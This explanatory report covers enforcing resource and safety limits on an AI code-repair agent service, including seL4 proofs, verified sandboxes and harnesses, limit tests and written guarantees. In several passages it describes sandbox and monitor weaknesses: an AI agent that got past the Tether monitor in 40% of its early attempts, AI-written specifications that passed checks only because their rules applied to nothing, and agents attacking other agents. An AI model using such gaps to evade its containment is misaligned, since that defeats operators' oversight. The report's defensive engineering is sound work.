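seL4 was the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code, which its developers completed in July 2009 according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. It is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary processes. This keeps the kernel to 10,000–12,000 lines, about a thousandth of the size of a conventional one. By Heiser's rule of thumb, that much code would still contain 10 to 36 bugs.

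Heiser, whose research group created seL4, describes several proofs that build on one another. The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code matches its specification. The compiler could still introduce errors when translating the C code into machine code, so separate tools prove that the machine code behaves as assumed in the central proof. Further proofs show that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, which means that a program can't read, change or block what it has no right to. Not every processor type has every proof. The verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August.

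The proof of availability depends on how seL4 handles memory. The kernel controls access through capabilities, each a right to use one particular object, such as a page of memory. At startup, the kernel keeps enough memory for its fixed data and a small stack, then gives the first process capabilities to all the rest. The kernel has no heap, a pool of memory that a program can draw on for new data as it runs.

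A program that wants another thread or a larger address space must therefore supply the memory in which the kernel records it. It does this by converting some of its free memory into a kernel object, which is called retyping. Suppose the first process gives a repair 4 GB. If the repair maps all of it in 4 KB pages, the kernel needs about a million page-table entries of eight bytes each, and those 8 MB come out of the 4 GB. A script that starts threads endlessly will exhaust only the repair's memory.

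Linux accounts for resources less strictly than seL4 and leaves some of the kernel's work uncharged. In seL4, a program must provide the memory for an object before the kernel can create it, so there is nothing to charge afterwards.

The first process can also take memory back. When it revokes a capability, the kernel cancels every capability derived from that one, and revoking the original capability frees the memory. The first process can therefore remove a whole repair, including sub-agents' processes it has no record of, as long as their memory came from that repair's share.

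These proofs can't establish that 4 GB was the right amount or that the operator entered it correctly. The first process and its configuration must still be trusted, because if a configuration mistake gives a repair 40 GB, seL4 will enforce that limit just as strictly.

### How seL4 limits processor time

Time budgets are a feature of the MCS version of seL4. MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 milliseconds of processor time every 100 milliseconds. A network driver must be able to interrupt it, or the system may lose incoming data. The driver is limited to 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20% of a core. The control loop can use the other 80% to finish its 20 milliseconds of work in about 25 milliseconds, well before its deadline.

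This limits a rate, as cpu.max does on Linux, so the operator still needs an outside clock or a running total to cap what a repair uses overall.

seL4 can also charge the time a service spends on a request to the program that made it. If a repair asks a file service to search a large directory, for example, the search uses the repair's time budget. Without such a rule, a program can cause far more processor use than its meter records, as Gao and colleagues found on Linux. The rule works only for services that the designer has set up to run on their clients' time.

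How closely a kernel can enforce a time budget also depends on how long its own operations take. If a task's time runs out during a kernel operation, the kernel may have to finish that operation before it can switch to another task. Worst-case timing analysis puts an upper limit on this delay, and therefore on the overrun, by examining the possible paths through the machine code and adding up the longest time each instruction could take on a given processor. If the longest operation took 20 microseconds, for example, a budget of 2 milliseconds could overrun by 1%.

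Heiser says that seL4 is the only kernel of its kind known to have a sound and complete analysis, so its result is a true upper bound. The original analysis was for Armv6 processors and went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. Heiser's group has recently repeated the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processor cores. Few servers use RISC-V, so an operator with ordinary server hardware doesn't yet have a comparable bound.

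In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the first proof of functional correctness for the version of seL4 with time budgets, on RISC-V, and planned to adapt it to 64-bit Arm next. Heiser had written in March that the proof was expected in 2027. It supplies the largest part of the verification that was missing. But it shows only that the code matches its specification, and Proofcraft did not say in its announcement that the confidentiality, integrity and availability proofs also cover this version.

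Another seL4 mechanism, the domain scheduler, divides time into fixed turns for groups of programs. Developers used to compile the schedule into the kernel, so it couldn't change while the system ran. Proofcraft has added a verified way to load a new schedule at run time, so a virtual machine can have long turns while it starts and shorter ones afterwards. A group given 2 milliseconds in every 10 can't take more, but when it is idle, no other group can use its turn.

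### What seL4's proofs leave out

The existing proofs cover only one processor core. One core supplies 30 core-minutes in 30 minutes, half of what a repair may use. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to systems that run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, but it hadn't finished when it reported on the work in April 2026.

The proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented and that the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly are correct. Version 17.0.0 of seL4 fixed problems in unverified configurations of the kernel and in parts of the verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of these problems. An operator who installs "verified seL4" should therefore check that the proofs cover the exact processor type and settings in use.

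Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a less obvious gap: nobody has fully proved that seL4's formal specification behaves as described in the manual developers use to write programs. The proof is especially difficult for a call that waits for another process, because the kernel may handle any number of unrelated events before the call returns. Sison reports that such proofs are nearly complete for a few cases.

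Sison also discusses leaks through caches, the small, fast memories that processors use to avoid waiting for main memory. One program can slow another down by displacing its cached data, and Sison worries that a program could use these delays to send secrets. The delays also affect budgets. A program that keeps losing its cached data gets less done in the same two microseconds, so a time budget guarantees it a share of the processor but not a fixed amount of work.

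Using seL4 for code repair would take considerable effort because the kernel has no file system, network support or drivers, and most test suites expect Linux. The operator could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. That Linux kernel would be as likely to have faults as any other, but seL4 would limit the whole virtual machine to its share of memory and time. The company Neutrality is building a cloud platform, Atoll, on this principle to keep different customers' workloads apart.

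### Proofs about sandboxes and harnesses

Researchers have also verified smaller pieces of software that stand between an agent and the machine. These are easier to verify than a kernel, but the proofs guarantee less about resource use.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified the checker in Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system that runs untrusted machine code inside another program. Before the code runs, the checker compares each instruction with a list of permitted ones. The permitted instructions can reach memory only through a few registers, and the system keeps the addresses in those registers within a 4 GiB region or a margin around it. Any access to the margin stops the program.

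Their proof checks each permitted instruction separately. If the registers meet certain conditions before an instruction runs, the instruction can't successfully read or write outside the region, and afterwards either the program has stopped or the registers still meet the conditions. The result therefore holds for programs of any length. The researchers had to write only about 20 lines of conditions by hand. A 160-core machine checked every permitted instruction in about 20 hours for each of LFI's two versions.

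LFI's region also limits memory, since the program can't directly use more than 4 GiB. But the program can call LFI's runtime to act for it, and the runtime is unverified. The proof doesn't limit running time. The checker accepts an endless loop of permitted instructions because the loop never leaves its region, so the host has to stop it with a timer.

#### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model

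Moon and Varshney's containment verification covers the harness. They treat the model as a procedure that may return any action the harness can accept, and prove that the harness follows its policy whichever action it receives. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on the model's training, capability or goals. In the ledger example, the model may submit any sequence of requests, including the huge request that exploits 32-bit arithmetic.

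Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified description of the harness obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of a detailed description matches a permitted step of the simplified one. A tool translates the verified program into Python, which the harness runs.

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small toolkit for building agents. The policy allows the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. The step limit bounds resource use only indirectly, because a tool call that runs all night counts as one step. Combined with a cap of 30,000 tokens per step, a limit of 30 steps would keep a task to 900,000 tokens.

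The same method could probably verify a complete token ledger, since the policy can depend on stored totals as well as the current action. Verifying a limit on elapsed time or memory would require a more detailed description of the system, because the present one leaves out timing and hardware.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the harness's approved actions. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a tool for running arbitrary commands defeats much of the purpose. The repair agent needs such a tool because it has to run whatever tests are in the client's repository. The verified harness could count the test runs, but another boundary would have to contain them.

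#### Checking the effects of commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles arbitrary commands by observing what they do. The system runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls. It translates the calls into simple actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks those actions against a policy. If the policy forbids an action, the system discards the changes and blocks any network request it was holding.

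The researchers proved seven properties of the policy they tested, for action sequences of any length. One is that data marked as secret stays on the local machine, even if the agent copies it through several files. On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. The scope excluded runs with background processes, database queries and attacks that only someone who understood the code's purpose could recognise. The proofs also depend on the system translating commands correctly, which early versions did not always do. An AI agent that tried to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of its attempts at first, and in none after two rounds of fixes.

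Tether doesn't limit processor time, memory or tokens, and its policy language isn't suited to doing so. Rules compare security labels, such as "public" and "secret", and check whether files or hosts are on a list. Reading the same secret file a thousand times leaves the agent with the same label as reading it once, so the rules can't keep a count. Tether also runs a command before checking it against the policy. Discarding a rejected command's file changes doesn't recover the processor time it used, and recording every system call makes the command slower. Operators therefore need limits on the environment where Tether tries out commands.

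| System | What the proof covers | Limit on memory | Limit on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 with time budgets | Kernel code matches its specification, on one RISC-V core | Each program's own share | A share of the core |
| LFI | Accepted code stays within its region | 4 GiB of direct use | None |
| Containment verification | The harness obeys its policy for any permitted model output | None | None, but it limits steps |
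| Tether | The policy protects data, files and privileges | None | None |

None of these proofs covers a token or spending budget. Khan's proof about reservations does, but it depends on assumptions about the provider that no proof about the operator's software can guarantee.

### The cost of proof

The first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years, excluding work on reusable tools. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Heiser says this is no more expensive than building high-assurance software by traditional methods, which give no comparable guarantee. Even if that is so for a kernel that many products share, few companies could justify the expense for their own harness.

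According to Heiser, the effort needed to verify a system grows with the square of the size of its specification. If Linux had a specification a thousand times as large as seL4's, verifying Linux the same way would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the software that encrypts messages in the app Signal, more than 30 times the length of the first seL4 proof. It suggests that AI can make formal verification practical for software that was previously too expensive to verify.

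Moon and Varshney also used AI to write their specifications and proofs. Each run took between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, which would cost between $5 and $51 at the example prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens. PocketFlow is much simpler than a kernel, but at that cost operators can probably now afford to verify a small harness.

Even when AI writes the proof, a person has to decide whether the specification is the right one. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's behaviour, which have to be trusted. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need 260 hours to review them.

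AI-written specifications need careful review. In some of Moon and Varshney's runs, the template for the safety rules had no place for an action that the harness performed. When the AI could see the harness's code, it left the nearest field empty, so the rule about that field held only because it applied to nothing. The result passed all three automatic quality checks. A token ledger could fail in the same way, because the rule "every recorded call stays within its reservation" is true of a harness that records no calls.

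The tools that check proofs can be wrong too. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs while a person reviews only the specifications. It found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, which are programs that search for proofs or counterexamples. Some solvers had reported that solvable problems had no solution. The system therefore requires solvers to supply evidence for their answers, and a separate verified program checks that evidence. When Philipp planted faults to test these safeguards, the verified checkers caught every one, but the tools meant to keep the agents to the rules failed in six places.

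The ledger is probably the part of the repair service most worth proving correct. The program can be short, its specification fits on a page, and every token limit depends on it. Heiser reports early work suggesting that automated tools can verify components of under 500 lines when seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. Even on ordinary Linux, a proof would rule out mistakes such as the 32-bit overflow, as long as the gateway that runs the ledger is on a machine the agent can't reach. The test environment is a poor candidate for proof because it contains whatever software the client sends.

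## Testing the limits and stating what they guarantee

A limit can look correct in a settings file but have no effect because the file never reached the machine or the counter covers the wrong process. The most reliable way to check is to exceed each limit on purpose before the service handles any client's work, and to measure the result from outside the environment under test.

Suppose the repair service runs the client's code in a virtual machine with two virtual processors and 3.4 GB of memory. The harness runs outside the virtual machine with 0.5 GB, and the hypervisor needs another 0.1 GB. A control group on the host limits all three together to two cores and 4 GB. A gateway on a separate machine holds the provider's key and the token ledger.

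### Exceeding each limit

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate memory without stopping | The virtual machine's kernel kills the test program and the harness reports it | The harness dies, or the group's memory on the host passes 4 GB |
| Keep 24 threads busy for a minute | The group's processor time rises by about 120 seconds | It rises by far more |
| Start 600 processes with a limit of 512 | The kernel refuses the last ones | All 600 start |
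| Sleep past the deadline | Everything stops, and the client gets the last saved patch or an error | The run ends only when the program wakes up |
| Leave a process running after the task ends | The group's "populated" field changes to 0 | The host still records processor time for the group |
| Spend from five agents at once | The ledger accepts only the calls that fit | It accepts more |
| Remove the token counts from responses | The ledger keeps each full reservation | The balance goes back up |
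| Disconnect the ledger's database | The gateway refuses every call | Calls still go through |
| Call the provider directly from a test script | The connection fails | The provider replies |

The test programs should stop themselves a little past each limit, for instance at 600 processes or 6 GB, so that a missing limit doesn't crash the machine.

The memory test has to write to the memory it allocates, not just reserve it. A second version should start fifty processes that take 100 MB each, to catch a limit that applies only to individual processes. The operator should also check the group's swap use on the host.

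The sleeping program in the deadline test should ignore the ordinary termination signal. A two-minute deadline is enough for most runs, but at least one should last the full 30 minutes. In another run, the operator should kill the harness halfway through. If the clock is inside the harness, the program will keep sleeping past the deadline.

For the background test, the program starts a process that detaches itself and keeps one core busy. The operator should run this test once with a task that finishes normally and once with a task that hits the deadline, since different code may clean up in each case.

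The spending tests can use a small stand-in server instead of a real model. The server can imitate the provider's responses at no cost, delay them so that calls overlap, and leave out the token counts. If the ledger has 100,000 tokens left and five agents each request 40,000 at once, two requests should be accepted and three refused. The balance must be too small to cover all five requests, or the test won't expose a missing lock. The test also needs a few hundred repetitions, since a race may show up only occasionally.

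The stand-in should also report half the true token count, and the gateway should raise an alarm because that count doesn't match its own measurement of the text it relayed. The stand-in can't show how the real provider behaves, such as whether its output cap includes reasoning, so checking that requires making a few paid calls and looking at the bill.

A very small spending limit is a useful test. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) describes tests from September in which a one-cent ceiling stopped his company's agents only after their estimated use had reached about 48 and 40 cents. These were estimates of usage under a subscription, not invoices. The test protocol had called the mechanism a reservation, but the records showed it stopped runs only after they crossed the ceiling.

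The size of the overshoot matters less than the error in the protocol. Any operator can test for this error by setting a limit below what one call uses. A system that reserves budget before each call will refuse the first call and use none of the budget, while a system that checks only after each call will let it through.

### When the measurement itself fails

If an enforcement point can't measure usage, it can let work continue, as Anthropic's gateway does by default, or refuse it. For a hard limit it should refuse, because otherwise anyone who can disrupt the measurement can remove the limit. An agent might do this by accident, for example by sending so many requests that the ledger's database stops responding.

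Refusing requests during a database fault stops every repair. That seems acceptable for this service because clients can resubmit their requests. A service that can't stop so abruptly could give each gateway a small allowance, such as 50,000 tokens, that the ledger has already deducted. The gateway can use those tokens during a fault without exceeding the total.

The same rule applies to the program that reads the group's processor time every second. If it gets no reading for ten seconds, it should end the task. With two cores, the task can use at most 20 core-seconds in that time.

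### Settings that fail silently

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lets a company restrict its agents through a central settings file. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for these files. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a checklist from the consulting firm Convective, quotes GitHub's reason for releasing it: malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The files cover permissions and sandboxing rather than budgets, but a budget file can fail in the same ways.

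A valid file may not take effect either. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that if a company distributes the file itself, any machine that doesn't receive it is unrestricted. Changes that GitHub's server distributes can take about an hour to reach a running client. An operator who tests a newly lowered limit during that hour might be testing the old one and draw the wrong conclusion.

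Some gaps depend on the machine. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, Copilot's command-line client may not follow a server's instruction to use a sandbox if the computer doesn't support one. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox stops programs from bypassing the network proxy, but on Windows programs can bypass it. An operator who counted tokens at such a proxy would miss the calls of any Windows program that did. When it extended the settings to more of its products in July, GitHub (2026) warned customers that "any client that sits outside your policy is a gap".

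Other settings in the file fail safely. An option called `failIfUnavailable` blocks all model and tool use if Copilot can't enforce a required sandbox. Another stops the client from using an old copy of the policy when it can't download the current one. Administrators have to switch both on, but a third safeguard is automatic. If the setting that bans automatic approval of commands contains a value the command-line client doesn't recognise, the client logs the problem and applies the ban.

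The repair service can do the same. Its start-up program should reject a settings file that contains an unknown key or lacks a limit, then read each value back from the running system before it accepts work. For a 4 GB limit, the group's memory.max file should contain 4294967296. If it still contains "max", the setting never took effect.

Reading a limit's value back confirms only that the kernel has loaded it, so tests are needed to show that the limit works. Convective recommends keeping the tests in a script and running them after every change, because a tool update can disable, without warning, a rule that worked at set-up. Running them weekly also makes sense, since the provider can change its service without notice.

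### A written guarantee for the repair service

With the tests passed, the operator can write down what the limits guarantee:

| Resource | Limit | Period | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million | One repair, including restarts and sub-agents | None, if no call exceeds its reservation |
| Model spending | $4 | One repair, including restarts and sub-agents | None, on the same condition and at the listed prices |
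| Memory | 4 GB | Any moment | Kernel memory not charged to the repair, amount unknown |
| Processor time | 60 core-minutes | One repair | Uncharged work on the host, up to the whole machine's 720 core-minutes |
| Elapsed time | 30 minutes | From request to patch | None in tests, with the clock set to 29 minutes 50 seconds |
| Sub-agents | Four, at any level | One repair | None |
| Model spending | $12,400 | A 31-day month with at most 100 repairs a day | None, on the same conditions as for one repair |

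Some of these rows have stronger evidence than others. The token limit follows from arithmetic if its assumptions hold. The time limit comes from a few dozen test runs in which every stop took less than ten seconds, but an overloaded machine might take longer. The processor limit relies on kernel accounting, which has known gaps. The provider's $13,000 account cap isn't in the table because the provider doesn't promise a maximum delay before the cap takes effect, but it is still a useful backstop.

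The guarantee depends on trusting the host's hardware, kernel and hypervisor, the program that holds the clock, the gateway with its ledger, the provider's servers, and the staff who can change any of these. seL4 would be a smaller kernel to trust, though the proofs for its time budgets are still incomplete. The guarantee does not depend on trusting the model, the client's code or the kernel inside the virtual machine, so the limits on memory, time and tokens should hold even if all three are hostile. The limit on sub-agents also depends on the harness, because only the harness can tell one agent from another.

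The engineer on duty may raise a repair's limits to two million tokens and $8. An agent may request an increase but can't approve it. The extra comes out of the day's $400 allowance, so the monthly total stays the same. The gateway logs each increase.

Any of the following would void the guarantee:

- The operator switches to a new model or provider without checking the input estimate and whether the output cap includes reasoning.
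- The provider raises its prices and the ledger still uses the old ones. This affects only the spending limits.
- Someone adds a credential or a network route that bypasses the gateway.
- Someone updates the host's kernel, the hypervisor or the gateway and doesn't repeat the tests.
- The gateway accepts calls while it can't reach its ledger, beyond any allowance already deducted.

### Bounded use and bounded effect

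The guarantee limits the resources a repair consumes but not what the repair does. A patch that removes a password check can be one line long and use no more of the budget than a good patch. Generating a 200-token command that deletes a client's database costs 0.3 cents at $15 per million output tokens. Any budget large enough for useful work also allows such actions, so preventing them depends on permissions, the isolation boundary and the person who reviews the patch.

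Agents can also achieve a lot on a small budget through legitimate work. In one labelling task set by Sonthalia and colleagues, agents had to label 2.62 million pairs of shoppers' searches and products by how relevant the product was to the search. Asking Claude Opus 5 about every pair would have cost an estimated $17,273. Working as an agent, the same model built a tool that labelled them all for an average of $26.28. The tool scored 0.499 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about 82% of the model's score when asked directly.

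GLM 5.3 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 0.472 on the same task for 83 cents. That would fit within the repair service's $4 limit, though perhaps not within its limit of a million tokens. The agents had a GPU and up to ten hours, and a repair has neither. Still, the tools they built almost never called a model once finished. A token budget doesn't restrict a program like this after the agent has written it. Only the limits on processor time and elapsed time, along with a clean stop, restrict how long it can run.

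### What a fixed budget buys over time

A fixed dollar budget also buys more work over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continues, $4 could pay for a repair next year that costs $20 to $40 today.

They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar figure of 3.22 a year for science questions (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75), and about 1.3 a year for cheaper hardware. It also cites much larger price falls, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score. These larger figures include price changes and the effect of training small models to do what large ones did before. The estimates vary too much to plan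 a budget around a single rate.

Counting tokens instead of dollars doesn't avoid the problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks more than 21,000 posted prices and finds that the price per token of the same models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The whole decline in the price of capability came from more capable models entering the market. A million tokens therefore cost about the same as before but buy better work. Because that improvement comes with new models, a token budget needs review when the service changes its model.

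By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. If an operator always switches to the strongest model, $4 may no longer cover a repair. The same amount would buy much more work from a model that matches last year's best.

### How much a larger budget helps

A low token budget would be a real safeguard if success at dangerous tasks rose steeply with the budget, but the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on offensive and defensive security work. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, agents succeeded more often with a larger budget because they could run more commands and had more chances to recover from mistakes. A larger budget did not meaningfully improve results on the defensive tasks, which involved investigating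 security records.

*AgentXploit* (2026) tests how well agents can find and carry out attacks on other AI agents' software. Quadrupling the token cap raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 38.4% to 45.8%. A system built for the purpose reached 59.3%, compared with 46.3% for Codex under the same cap. Better design therefore raised the success rate more than quadrupling the cap did, and a token limit can't prevent gains from better design.

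Some models hardly benefit from more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one that hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the limit to five million barely changed its success rate, because it had been using up its budget on problems it couldn't solve. Hitting a limit is therefore poor evidence that the limit kept a model from solving the task.

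An operator can't infer from these results that a million tokens is too few to complete a given harmful task. The number of tokens needed depends on the model and the harness, and it can change with the next release of either.

### Scale, persistence and the number of attempts

Budgets still restrict harm that takes a lot of resources. Mining cryptocurrency, guessing passwords and scanning a large network all need sustained computation or traffic, and a repair that involves any of them is limited to two cores for 30 minutes. Time limits also restrict how long agents can keep running. A 30-minute limit would have stopped the two research agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

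The effect on repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and each attempt uses *c* tokens. A budget of *B* tokens allows *B*/*c* attempts, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*).

With *p* = 1% and *c* = 50,000, a budget of one million tokens allows 20 attempts and gives an 18% chance of at least one success, while ten million tokens allow 200 attempts and raise the chance to 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, because an agent can learn from its failures and become more likely to succeed on later attempts.

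The formula also shows that a fixed token budget gives less protection against a more efficient model. If the model needs a third of the tokens per attempt, a million tokens allow 60 attempts instead of 20, and the chance that the attack succeeds rises from 18% to 45%. The operator could keep it at 18% by cutting the budget to a third, but that might leave too little for difficult repairs. And if all of a day's 100 repairs made the same attack, they would have 2,000 attempts between them and would almost certainly succeed, even though each repair stayed within its budget. A limit on attempts therefore has to cover all the runs that can reach the same target, and it works best when someone investigates the first few failures.
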